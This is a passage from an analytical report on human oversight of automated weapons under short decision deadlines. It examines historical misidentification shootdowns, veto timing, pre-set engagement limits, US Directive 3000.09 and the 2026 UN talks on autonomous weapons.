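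His argument is strongest for actions that the commander did not foresee. A captain who switches on an automatic gun during a missile attack has authorized it to fire at missiles faster than anyone can review the shots, but has not authorized it to fire at a returning helicopter. Authority given in advance can therefore cover fast shots, as long as the captain can predict what the gun will fire at.

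Oktenli also warns that a series of harmless-looking steps can lead to harm. A supervisor who checks each step separately might let a drone move closer, scan a street and follow a vehicle without considering the attack that these steps make possible.

He wants a mechanism outside the AI system to check its permission to act, so that an enemy who deceives the AI cannot also make it exceed its limits. The system would pause before a high-stakes action and abort if authorization did not arrive in time. How much it could do without approval would depend on the target. It might gather more sensor data by itself but need a person's approval for a strike near protected civilian infrastructure.

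The pause effectively means that a person must approve an attack rather than veto it. In the 5-second example, this raises the share of wrong attacks stopped from 40 to 73 percent but also prevents a third of the correct ones. That tradeoff is worthwhile for a strike near a power station, since the strike can usually wait, but not for a ship with a missile seconds away.

An external check could reliably enforce a time limit or a map boundary, but a faulty track would probably cause errors in both the check and the weapon.

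### Training, displays and fewer alerts

Supervision can improve if people respond faster or recognize more errors. Puscas (2022) argues in *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* that an interface can give operators effective control if it is easy to use and they are adequately trained. She adds that both conditions become harder to meet as weapons use more AI.

The table shows two changes to the hypothetical supervisor: the median response time falls from 4 seconds to 3, and the share of errors the supervisor recognizes rises from 60 to 80 percent.

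| Change | Stopped in 3 s | Stopped in 5 s | Stopped in 10 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 40% | 58% |
| Faster response | 30% | 51% | 60% |
| Better recognition | 23% | 54% | 77% |
| Both | 40% | 68% | 79% |

Faster responses help most in the 3-second window, and better recognition helps far more in the 10-second window. Crews with different deadlines may therefore need different training. Even with both improvements, 60 percent of wrong attacks still go ahead in the 3-second window.

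Practice can plausibly save a supervisor about a second, since drivers in the studies that Zhang and colleagues compared took over about that much faster the second time than the first. But those drivers had just seen a similar event, whereas a weapon's next mistake may not resemble its last.

The evidence that training improves recognition is weaker. The West Point cadets followed wrong advice less often, but Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove training was the reason. The cadets knew more about AI and were better at the task in practice. The difference in following wrong advice remained after the statistical model adjusted for both, but cadets may differ from other young people in ways the model did not include. A stronger test would randomly assign similar crews to different training and then give them all the same faulty recommendations.

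Better alerts can help people notice sooner. In the driving studies, drivers responded about 1.4 seconds faster to a sound or vibration than to a visual warning alone, although each comparison rested on five or fewer studies. The benefit might be smaller in a ship's control room, where other alarms may be sounding.

Displays can also help people understand what they notice. The US Navy's experimental display of each track's history helped officers identify critical threats and defend against them. This is encouraging for supervision, but the officers made the decisions themselves, so the experiment did not test whether they would overrule a machine that had already chosen a target.

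Explaining the AI's reasoning gives the supervisor more to read. Puscas warns that dashboards showing part of an AI's process can add enough complexity to compromise human control. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review which found that the most effective designs encourage people to verify a recommendation independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust. For a supervisor with 5 seconds to decide, a camera image of the target may be more useful than a paragraph about why the software chose it.

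Cowen and Williams propose that operators critique the machine's decisions and consider "what-if" cases. Crews have no time for this during a very short engagement, but they could do it beforehand, when they choose the weapon's settings. For example, they could ask what the system would do if a friendly helicopter returned without a working transponder.

Reducing the number of alerts gives a supervisor more time for each one, but it also means that some attacks get no human check. Suppose that 1,000 attacks include 10 wrong ones, and that a supervisor who reviews them all recognizes six of the 10. If a filter flagged eight of the wrong attacks and 5 percent of the correct ones, the supervisor would have about 58 alerts to review, and the other two wrong attacks would go ahead unchecked. To stop more than six, the supervisor would have to recognize more than 75 percent of the wrong attacks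 among the alerts, compared with 60 percent without the filter.

Cowen and Williams suggest that simulated events can help keep operators alert. Trainers can also use these events to test whether supervision is working. If they insert 100 wrong attacks into a series of exercises and the supervisor stops 60 in time, the crew can estimate the success rate under those conditions to within about 10 percentage points. The rate in combat could be lower, since real mistakes are rarer and the supervisor may not be expecting one. Records of real engagements are harder to interpret. If a supervisor has watched 1,000 attacks without using the veto, the machine may have made no mistakes, or the supervisor may have stopped checking.

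## What past engagements show about people, machines and time

Investigators have reconstructed several engagements in enough detail to compare how long crews had, what their equipment showed and what people did. Six of these engagements went badly wrong. In the three with the best-documented timing, crews had between one and about four minutes, far longer than the 9 to 15 seconds that the captain of the Mason described having in the Red Sea.

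### USS Stark, 1987

On the evening of 17 May 1987, during the Iran-Iraq War, an Iraqi jet flew down the Persian Gulf and fired two Exocet missiles at the American frigate USS Stark. Both hit, and 37 sailors died. The jet had turned toward the ship about four minutes before the first missile struck, and launched that missile from roughly 40 kilometers away about two minutes before impact.

The Stark's crew had good information about the jet. An American radar plane had reported it much earlier, and the ship's own radar had followed it from more than 100 kilometers away. The ship's electronic-warfare receiver also picked up the jet's radar signal and the change in that signal when the radar locked on to the ship. But the equipment did not alert the crew to the missiles, and a lookout saw the first one seconds before it hit.

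Iraqi jets often flew similar routes to attack ships trading with Iran, and the officers on watch expected this one to pass by too. They were slow to notice its turn and delayed sending a radio warning, so they first challenged the pilot at about the time he attacked. They never fired a weapon. The Phalanx gun was on standby, and the crew armed the decoy launchers too late to use them.

Rear Admiral Grant Sharp, who led the US Navy's inquiry, concluded that the rules of engagement had allowed the captain to defend his ship, and blamed poor readiness and leadership. The Navy removed the captain from command.

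The attack on the Stark offers only limited support for automatic weapons. In automatic mode, the ship's gun could have fired without anyone recognizing the threat, but someone would still have had to turn the ship. The gun was at the stern and the missiles came from ahead, where the ship's own structure blocked its fire. The officers ran out of time mainly because they believed for several minutes that they were not under attack.

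### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai. About seven minutes later, the cruiser shot the airliner down, killing all 290 people aboard. The Navy's investigators, under Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that the captain had about 3 minutes and 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire.

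The cruiser's Aegis system correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing and sending a civilian identification code. But the crew also received one misleading clue, a military code that they associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. An operator had left his equipment set to question the area around Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The military code probably came from one of those aircraft on the ground.

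Someone then called the track an F-14, and most of the team came to accept it. Crew members reported that the aircraft was descending and speeding up toward the ship, but it was climbing through about 12,000 feet. One officer suggested it might be a commercial flight. The crew sent several radio warnings and got no reply. The captain let the aircraft pass the distance at which he had first planned to fire, and approved the launch when the plane was less than 20 kilometers away.

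Fogarty's team found that Aegis had worked properly. They concluded that stress and the expectation of an attack had probably led people to distort the data without realizing it. Later analysts have suggested that people may have looked up the wrong track number. The system had given the airliner a new number, and its old one had passed to an American jet that was descending far away, so anyone who looked up the old number would have seen that jet's descent.

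The captain of the USS Sides, a frigate nearby, saw the same track and judged that it was not a threat. He had about as much time as the crew of the Vincennes, but he was not fighting gunboats. This suggests that the Vincennes crew could have reached the same judgment in the time they had, although comparing two ships cannot show how much the gunboats affected their decision.

A program that compared successive altitudes would have reported the climb correctly. It would still have needed a way to weigh the civilian code against the military one. The officers also knew what had happened to the Stark 14 months earlier, which made waiting look dangerous.

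### The British Tornado, 2003

In the first days of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. According to the British Ministry of Defence's summary, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire.

Most other accounts agree. FlightGlobal puts the time at less than a minute, and a newspaper report reproduced in the AI Incident Database gives 60 seconds. The Cove, a professional site run by the Australian Army, also gives about a minute for the decision, but reports that three minutes passed between the system classifying the Tornado as a missile and the interceptor destroying it. The two figures do not conflict, because the longer period includes a repeated identification check and the interceptor's flight.

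ARI gives a very different figure, less than ten seconds from detection to impact. It cites Hawley, but he gives no such time. The figure is also implausible. FlightGlobal reports that the interceptor hit the Tornado 25 kilometers from the battery. Even if the crew had launched it at the instant of detection, the interceptor would have had to average more than 2,500 meters per second, well above the usual figures for a Patriot missile's top speed.

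The error weakens ARI's argument, because the group uses the Patriot shootdowns to support a five-second minimum for human decisions. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about 12 times that long and still made the wrong choice.

The battery's display showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight toward the crew. The computer chose that symbol partly because of the object's flight path and partly because the object had not answered an identification signal. The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide, rather than just the ones Iraq was likely to have, and a jet descending to land met them.

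The Patriot crew questioned the track electronically, got no reply and fired one missile. US Central Command concluded that they had acted in "perceived self-defense" and within their rules of engagement, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. FlightGlobal adds that the operators were newly trained and were monitoring up to 50 tracks. Their battery had successfully engaged a real Iraqi missile the day before, which may have made another missile seem more likely.

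The British board of inquiry identified eight contributory factors, several of which involved missing checks. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that produced no warning in the cockpit. The battery's crew could also have requested an unencrypted reply, but nobody had loaded the codes. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew relied on a radio relay through another battery and could not see the wider air picture. The Cove reports that the other Tornado in the pair had a working transponder. Had the battery's crew known that two friendly jets were flying together, they might have questioned the missile symbol.

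These checks were less independent than they seemed. The board thought that the poor communications might also have made it harder for the battery to get the codes. Suppose the encrypted reply, the unencrypted reply and the wider air picture each fail one time in ten. All three will fail together once in 1,000 cases if the failures are independent, but once in 100 if one fault always disables two of the checks.

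The board also concluded that waiting would probably have saved the Tornado, because the computer would have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. The delay would have helped even if the crew had done no further thinking, since the radar would have collected more evidence. But waiting would have been dangerous if the track had been a real missile, and the crew's training had focused on recognizing threats rather than false alarms.

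A later Army Research Laboratory assessment concluded that the crews did not bear most of the responsibility. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* explains that the laboratory's team traced the crews' apparent errors to decisions that designers, testers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier.

### The American F/A-18, 2003

After the Tornado's loss, commanders added a step that was supposed to give people a second look. Hawley explains that the batteries stayed in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby. The computer could still select a target, but it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

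| | Launchers on standby | Launchers ready |
|---|---|---|
| Semiautomatic mode | Nothing fires | The system waits for an operator to approve |
| Automatic mode | Nothing fires | The system fires unless an operator stops it |

On 2 April, 11 days after the Tornado's loss, the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference with the radar. He does not say how long the officers had, but notes that engagements with ballistic missiles are often too short for a battery to ask the Air Force for permission.

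The tactical director, the officer in charge at the battalion's control post, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He wanted the batteries to prepare in case he decided to fire. But they were in automatic mode and the computer already had a target, so only the launchers' standby setting was preventing a launch. When the crews took the launchers off standby, the first available one fired.

Commanders had kept the launchers on standby to restore the human approval that automatic mode leaves out. Changing them to ready therefore meant approving an attack, though it still sounded like preparation. Hawley thinks the tactical director either did not know this or forgot it under pressure.

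The interceptor was a PAC-3, which turns on its own seeker as it approaches a target. According to Hawley, it searched for the missile, found a US Navy F/A-18 instead and destroyed it, killing the pilot.

Central Command's summary, as described in a press report in the AI Incident Database, gives a different account of the first mistake. In that account, the battery mistook the F/A-18 itself for an Iraqi missile and notified a coordination center, which made the same mistake. The two accounts disagree about whether the jet produced the false missile track. If Central Command is right, the coordination center's agreement may have added little evidence, because the center may have relied on the same data.

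An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not ending the engagement after launch. Hawley considers this hindsight bias, the tendency to think that an outcome was easier to foresee than it was. He doubts that the crew knew they had fired at an F/A-18, since their system had shown them a missile. Hawley had been warning the Army about automatic mode since 1992, so he had some reason to see the accident as proof that he was right. Still, his criticism of the reprimand is convincing unless investigators can show that the director had evidence that the target was not a missile and enough time to act on it.

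The response to the second shootdown shows how hard it was to fix the problem by restricting Patriot. The Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defense. Hawley writes that this effectively took Patriot out of the fight. The restriction did no harm in that war only because Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles.

### Patriot's record across the war

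The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance throughout the invasion. Patriot batteries engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. The panel counted eight interceptions as successes and the ninth as a probable success. None of the missiles caused damage or deaths.

Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, so Patriot shot down roughly one friendly aircraft for every 20,000 flights. Yet two of its 11 engagements, or 18 percent, were against friendly aircraft, because friendly flights outnumbered incoming missiles by more than 4,000 to one. The Defense Science Board thought Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks better than a sky crowded with friendly aircraft, and recommended giving operators more control.

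The panel also found that the encrypted identification system had performed very poorly, as it had in many earlier training exercises. In a third incident, an American aircraft fired on a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy missile system. The panel cautioned that the data were often too limited to establish the exact causes of these accidents.

### Ukraine International Airlines flight 752, 2020

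On 8 January 2020 Iran's Revolutionary Guard shot down Ukraine International Airlines flight 752 about three minutes after it took off from Tehran, killing all 176 people aboard. Iran had fired missiles at American forces in Iraq a few hours earlier and expected retaliation, but it had not closed its airspace to airliners.

Amir Ali Hajizadeh, who commanded the Guard's aerospace force, said afterward that the operator had ten seconds to decide. His force had fired the missiles, so his word alone is weak evidence for the figure.

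Iran's accident investigators reported that the crew had moved their air-defense vehicle and failed to realign it, so the directions on their display were wrong by about 105 degrees. An airliner flying away from Tehran's international airport appeared to be approaching the city from the southwest.

The operator took it for a hostile target. He tried to report it to a coordination center, but the message did not get through, and he fired without the approval that procedures required. About half a minute later, he saw that the target was still flying and fired again. He had checked whether the first shot had worked, but this did not lead him to reconsider what he was shooting at.

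Iran's investigators described a chain of mistakes that began with the alignment error. Canada, which lost dozens of citizens in the crash, appointed its own forensic team. The team found no evidence that Iran had planned the attack, but it criticized the Iranian account for leaving important claims unexplained and unsupported. There is much stronger evidence that the Guard misidentified the airliner than there is for exactly why it did.

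The alignment error would not have changed the target's measured speed or altitude, so it cannot explain everything on the display. Flight 752 was climbing, and its speed of about 140 meters per second was slow for a cruise missile. The crew probably had some correct data that could have made them doubt the threat. Public accounts do not establish which data the operator looked at, and he may not have had time to look at much if he really had ten seconds.

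### USS Gettysburg, 2024

In the December 2024 friendly-fire incident in the Red Sea, the cruiser Gettysburg launched two missiles within about a minute. It was in charge of air defense for the carrier USS Harry S. Truman and its escorts, which were under attack from Houthi drones and cruise missiles that night. Press accounts of the investigation do not report how long the captain had to decide.

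The crew mistook the first jet for a Houthi anti-ship cruise missile, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The ship's identification equipment had been failing intermittently, sometimes showing old replies or not matching replies with tracks from other sensors. The sailors on watch did not know it was failing. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* reports that Link 16, the radio network that ships and aircraft use to share their positions, had also been down for about three hours that evening.

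Two other sources of information were limited. The ship had reduced its main radar's coverage so that a helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before the engagements. A radar plane overhead was having trouble with its radar.

The failing equipment made a missing identification reply weaker evidence that an aircraft was hostile. In the earlier example of 990 friendly and 10 hostile aircraft, a third of the silent ones were hostile. If a fault raised the failure rate for friendly aircraft from 2 percent to 50 percent, 495 of them would be silent, and only about 2 percent of all silent aircraft would be hostile. A crew that did not know about the fault would greatly overestimate the chance that a silent aircraft was hostile.

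People watching from the Gettysburg believed all friendly aircraft had landed. Earlier, the carrier's staff had assigned jets returning from a strike to hunt for drones, which surprised the captain, and he had called his superiors to object. After the ship fired, some calls to stop went unheard or were ignored.

The investigators called the captain's decision wrong "when measured against the totality of information available" to him, and concluded that action at several levels could have prevented it. The cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days operating with the carrier's group, and its crew had not helped plan that day's strikes. The Navy relieved the captain in January 2025.

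Navy officials told The War Zone that the identification problem affected other ships too, and that the Navy had since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis. Because other ships had the same fault, it cannot by itself explain why this one fired on friendly jets. The captain and his team also lacked a clear picture of who was flying where, though they might have pieced one together from other information.

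### Red Sea defenses that worked

The best-known successes under short deadlines also come from the Red Sea. The captains of the Mason and the Carney estimated that they had at most about 20 seconds to decide. Another destroyer's crew shot down a cruise missile only a mile away. By December 2024, Houthi forces had tried to engage US Navy ships and aircraft more than 200 times, according to Air Force Times.

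These crews succeeded with only seconds to decide, whereas the crews of the Stark and the Vincennes had minutes and failed. The kind of target probably explains part of the difference. Few friendly objects fly like a ballistic missile, so a crew that detects such a missile can concentrate on where it is going and how to stop it. A returning friendly jet is easier to mistake for a cruise missile, especially if the identification equipment is faulty.

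Preparation probably mattered too. The Carney's crew had planned responses and months of practice, whereas the Gettysburg had entered the Red Sea only a few days before it fired on the jets. But the Gettysburg also had worse equipment, so this comparison cannot separate the effects of preparation and equipment.

Successful interceptions are weak evidence of how well a crew can recognize a harmless aircraft, because a crew that fired at everything would also stop missiles. To measure that ability, the Navy would need to count the friendly and civilian aircraft that crews left alone, including those that looked threatening at first.

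### Comparing the failures

The six cases do not divide neatly between human and machine error. The table groups them by the most important failure in each and gives the best available figure for the time to decide.

| Main failure | Case | Time to decide | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| People did not act in time | USS Stark, 1987 | About 4 minutes after the jet turned | Officers expected the jet to pass |
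| People accepted a machine error | British Tornado, 2003 | About 1 minute | Broad criteria labeled a jet a missile |
| People accepted a machine error | US F/A-18, 2003 | Not known | The system showed a false missile track, and an order to prepare let it fire |
| People accepted a machine error | Flight 752, 2020 | 10 seconds, according to an Iranian commander | A misaligned system showed the wrong direction |
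| People erred despite correct data | USS Vincennes, 1988 | 3 minutes 40 seconds | The crew reported a climbing airliner as descending |
| Machine and human errors combined | USS Gettysburg, 2024 | Not known | Identification equipment failed, and the team missed other evidence |

The machine errors also had human causes. People wrote the criteria that matched the Tornado, and the Iranian crew failed to align their equipment. Automation bias fits the Tornado case well but the Vincennes case poorly, because the Vincennes crew would have done better to trust the altitude their system displayed.

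Requiring a person to approve each attack would clearly have changed only the F/A-18 case. The tactical director did not intend to attack anything when he gave his order, so such a rule might have saved the pilot. In the other four shootdowns, a person had already decided to fire, and the Stark's crew did not fire at all.

In several cases, the mistaken identification also created the deadline. The crew of the Vincennes thought they had only minutes to decide because they mistook an airliner 20 kilometers away for an attacking fighter. They could not wait until they were sure, because the Stark's officers had waited and lost 37 sailors. But they could have treated doubt about the aircraft's identity as doubt about the deadline too.

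A list of accidents cannot show how often crews make mistakes or whether shorter deadlines cause more of them. Suppose crews get two wrong out of 1,000 decisions made in under 30 seconds, and two wrong out of 50 made with more than a minute available. The list would contain two cases of each kind, even though the error rate was 0.2 percent for the fast decisions and 4 percent for the slow ones.

Even a complete count of accidents may leave a wide range of possible rates. If mistakes like the two Patriot shootdowns occurred independently at a steady rate, two in one war would be consistent with a long-run average from about one every four such wars to seven per war. The real uncertainty is larger because the first shootdown changed how the batteries operated before the second.

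The cases are also poor evidence about newer AI, because the weapons relied largely on fixed rules rather than classifiers that learn from examples. A learned classifier might have recognized the Tornado as a jet, or it might have failed on some other aircraft that its designers never considered.

Finally, these inquiries cannot show how often people prevent a machine's mistakes, because mistakes caught in time rarely lead to a public investigation. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of Patriot's "close calls" with friendly aircraft in the 1991 Gulf War. On the night of the Gettysburg shootdown, the ship also targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire, and learning why could be as useful as learning why the crew fired at the first two.

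## Rules on human judgment in time-critical engagements

A captain who has no time to judge each missile can still decide beforehand what the ship's weapons may attack, where, for how long and in which mode. Governments disagree about whether this advance judgment is enough. The disagreement affects American policy, the UN talks of 2026 and a proposal to guarantee people at least five seconds to decide.

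### Limits set in advance

Suppose the captain of the hypothetical ship expects missiles from a coast to the east, and the navy has publicly warned aircraft and ships to avoid the area in between. From 1 to 2 p.m., the captain lets the ship's defense system fire automatically, but only at objects that meet every condition in the table. The system waits for approval before firing at anything else.

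| Limit | Setting | What people still judge |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Faster than 600 m/s | Aircraft, drones and slower missiles |
| Height | Below 100 meters | Anything higher, including ballistic missiles |
| Course | Will pass within 500 meters of the ship | Objects flying past |
| Area | The declared area, a quarter-circle to the east out to 15 km | Objects from other directions |
| Duration | One hour | Everything after 2 p.m. |

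The captain has decided that, in this area and during this hour, any object flying toward the ship above a set speed and below a set altitude is a missile, and that waiting is more dangerous than risking a mistake. The machine determines whether a track meets these conditions, and selects which track to engage first and when to fire. It may not classify a slower aircraft as hostile, attack the launcher that fired the missile, or extend the time limit.

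The speed limit does the most to protect friendly jets, because they do not normally fly at 600 meters per second close to the sea. It also leaves slower missiles to the crew, who by the earlier formula have about 20 seconds to decide on a missile just under the limit and longer on slower ones. If the captain lowered the limit to 250 meters per second, the machine could respond to both hypothetical missiles, but it could also fire at a friendly jet returning fast and low.

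Limits like these would have excluded both airliners that crews shot down, because Flight 752 was too slow and the one that the Vincennes destroyed was too high. But such limits depend on accurate measurements, and a system using the misaligned Iranian vehicle's direction readings would have put an approved area in the wrong place.

The Tornado case shows that limits set in advance can themselves be flawed. Before the engagement, people had chosen the broad criteria that classified the aircraft as a missile.

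A judgment can also go out of date, as in the earlier example of a crew setting an automatic mode at dawn. If the permitted area moves with the ship, at 10 meters per second it will move 36 kilometers in an hour, perhaps over fishing boats that nobody had checked for. Fixing the area on the map avoids this, but the ship may then sail out of it.

Narrow limits also leave gaps in the defense. If fast, low objects came from random directions at random times, only about 1 in 96 would come from the eastern quarter during that hour. The other 95 would include harmless objects that the limits protect and missiles that the crew would have to handle themselves. The captain therefore needs a good reason to expect an attack from the east at that time.

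### What the American directive requires

Directive 3000.09, the 2023 Department of Defense policy on autonomy in weapons, would allow a commander to set a weapon's limits in advance and let it fire without anyone approving the shot. The directive requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not specify those levels or set a minimum time for a decision, so the commander's choice of limits can count as human judgment. Weapons must also complete their engagements within a time frame and area consistent with what the commander and operators intended. If they cannot, they must stop or get more input from an operator.

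Most new autonomous weapons need senior approval before formal development and again before the military fields them. The first approval must come from the under secretaries for policy and for research, and from the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest-ranking American officer. For the second, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research. The deputy secretary can waive the review if there is an urgent military need.

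The ship's defense might not need this review. The directive exempts operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed ships, vehicles or bases against time-critical or saturation attacks, as long as they target equipment rather than people. A similar exemption covers weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels on operations. Exempt weapons still need testing and legal review.

The exemption fits the physical constraints fairly well, since threats impose the shortest deadlines in local defense. But "operator-supervised" can describe very different amounts of control. The hypothetical supervisor stopped more than three times as many wrong attacks with 10 seconds to veto them as with 3. Against a grenade, a supervisor cannot stop a mistaken first shot but can switch the system off before it repeats the mistake.

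The policy may soon change. A presidential memorandum in early June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it, according to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a Spanish version of a Bloomberg report. That period ended in early September, but no new version appears to be public, so outsiders still have to rely on the 2023 text. The Pentagon could have revised the policy quietly, as it did with its targeting doctrine, which took effect about two months before Bloomberg reported it.

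A revision could fill a gap in that doctrine, which calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" on decisions made with AI but does not supply them, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The revision could also widen the exemption from senior review to cover time-critical attacks on enemy launchers as well as local defense. New weapons could then skip the review even when commanders would have minutes or hours to choose a target.

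### Control over the weapon or over its effects

Many governments and campaigners want a stricter standard called "meaningful human control". The British advocacy group Article 36 introduced the phrase in 2013, and it has no agreed definition. Horowitz and Scharre proposed three parts: people make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon; they know enough about the target, the weapon and the situation to act lawfully; and the weapon has been tested and its operators trained so that they can control it.

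The hypothetical captain could meet this standard if the checks on the area were good, but would fail one that requires someone to think about each target, as Sharkey's strongest form of control does.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) accepts that people can exercise control in advance. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the expert group's debate, the ICRC's delegate says that the law does not necessarily require direct human control over the weapon, but does require people to control its effects in the circumstances of a specific attack. That means they must be able to anticipate, direct and limit those effects.

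This reading is workable when seconds matter, but the ICRC combines it with firm restrictions. It wants governments to ban autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot predict, as Anews reports, and those that target people directly. In its working paper, the ICRC (2026) also proposes limiting other autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", meaning targets that are always military, such as warships or missiles.

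A house that soldiers are using can also be a lawful target, but only because of how they are using it. If they leave and a family returns, the house is civilian again, and a weapon that recognizes the building may not detect the change. A missile flying toward a ship remains a military target throughout its flight, so the ship's defense would pass this test as long as the target really was a missile.

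The ICRC's delegate also wanted to restore an earlier draft's limit on the number of engagements. On the hypothetical ship, the captain might allow eight automatic launches before the system needed permission for more. If jamming filled the display with false missiles, the limit would stop the system from emptying the ship's magazine. It would also force the crew to act during a real attack by nine missiles.

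### What the law requires when time is short

International humanitarian law, which applies in armed conflict, imposes duties on the people who use a weapon. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) lists three that are central to the dispute: distinguishing between civilians and combatants, avoiding disproportionate harm to civilians, and taking feasible precautions. The main treaty text is Additional Protocol I of 1977. The United States has not ratified it but accepts these basic principles.

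The rule of distinction requires attackers to direct attacks only at military targets. The hypothetical captain tries to ensure this by choosing conditions that only a missile is likely to meet. The law cannot prevent every honest mistake, but a short deadline does not make an airliner a lawful target.

Proportionality forbids an attack if its expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. A program that measures speed and height cannot make that comparison, but the captain can make it beforehand for a whole class of attacks. Over open water, the main danger to civilians may be debris falling on an unseen boat, while the advantage is saving the ship and its crew. In a busy harbor, the same settings could put hundreds of people at risk, so they could be unlawful there even if they are lawful at sea.

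Time matters most for the duty to take precautions, because that duty covers only what is feasible. Governments commonly understand this as what is practically possible in the circumstances at the time. A crew with 9 seconds to act cannot phone an air traffic control center, but they may have had all morning to do so. They could also have loaded identification codes, tested their equipment and asked when friendly jets were due back. A deadline of seconds excuses a crew from checks they no longer have time to make, but does not necessarily excuse their failure to make them earlier.

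The protocol also requires people to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. It is easier to argue that someone should keep checking the target when the weapon's flight is long, because the crew has more time to abort. A mistake is unlikely to become apparent if nobody is watching, so a commander should not be able to avoid the duty by leaving the console unstaffed.

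Several governments stressed in the UN debate that these judgments concern the future. Singapore's delegate pointed out that legality depends on the effects people anticipate and does not require perfect prediction. The British delegate argued that people make the legal judgment and then carry it out through controls on their forces and equipment. On that view, the captain's one-hour limit is part of obeying the law.

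Russia argues that existing law is enough. Its delegate told a preparatory meeting in September 2026 that there were no convincing arguments for new restrictions, that autonomous weapons could reduce harm, and that each state should decide how to exercise human control. His statement appears in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, which is also an automatic transcript.

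The argument for relying on existing law is stronger than critics sometimes admit, because the legal duties already apply to every weapon, and a treaty with a fixed time limit could prevent a useful defense or be out of date within a few years. The ICRC itself told the expert group that limits on targets, area and duration follow from existing law and reflect current military practice.

But governments do not agree on what the law requires of autonomous weapons. The ICRC considers those limits a minimum that users must always apply, though the details vary. Canada told the same meeting that it did not regard them as existing or cumulative obligations. One navy could therefore let an automatic mode run for an hour and another for six months, and both could claim to follow the same law. Austria warned that a "myriad of national approaches" could undermine the law.

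New rules for the ship's defense might only require what a careful captain already does. They would matter far more for a drone that searches a town for people who look like fighters. In a town, civilians and fighters mix, the situation can change within minutes, and a description set in advance is a poor substitute for looking at the person.

### The elements adopted in September 2026

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its expert group spent three years writing elements for a possible new instrument and adopted them by consensus on 5 September 2026. The text is non-binding, according to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*.

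The elements begin by describing the weapons they cover. Shortly before the adoption, the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, recorded that the description depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers built it for. According to the United Nations transcript, a system is covered if people give it a category of targets and it selects objects within that category. He distinguished this from a "specific group of targets", which the attackers have identified themselves, such as a particular formation.

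Under this reading, the hypothetical ship's defense is an autonomous weapon during that hour, because the captain has chosen only a category of target. If the captain instead looked at four tracks on the display and ordered the system to destroy them, the captain would have chosen a specific group.

The CCW Group of Governmental Experts argued at length about the human role. Its *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), an earlier draft, used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* shows that the chair had already asked governments whether this could mean control exercised before the system selects a target.

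The adopted text requires "control and human judgment" rather than "human judgment and control". Israel's delegate had supported this order because the other could suggest that people must keep controlling the system while it operates. Britain also preferred the new wording and argued that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls a military needs. Bangladesh worried that indirect control could become remote or merely procedural.

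Singapore most directly raised the problem of having only seconds to act. Its delegate was responding to a proposed edit that would have required people to keep the capacity to act on their judgment "throughout the operation of the system". The delegate gave the example of air defense against threats that arrive within seconds, when a person is unlikely to be able to intervene meaningfully.

The chair's summary of the adopted elements includes measures for exercising control and judgment, but no minimum decision time and no duty of constant intervention. Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the text does not require constant direct control and allows a system to act within limits that a person authorized beforehand, including to protect itself. Other governments could interpret the compromise wording differently.

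Late changes weakened the text, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). The changes removed references to design and development, ethics, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Human Rights Watch blames states including Russia and the United States, but still considers the text a good enough basis for negotiating a treaty.

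Losing predictability matters particularly for fast weapons, because a captain who sets limits in advance relies on the weapon to behave as expected within them. The chair's summary retains a requirement that people can understand the use and anticipated effects of a weapon in different circumstances, which partly overlaps with predictability. Without traceability, investigators may struggle to tell whether a mistake came from the captain's limits, a faulty measurement or the software.

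### The two-year mandate

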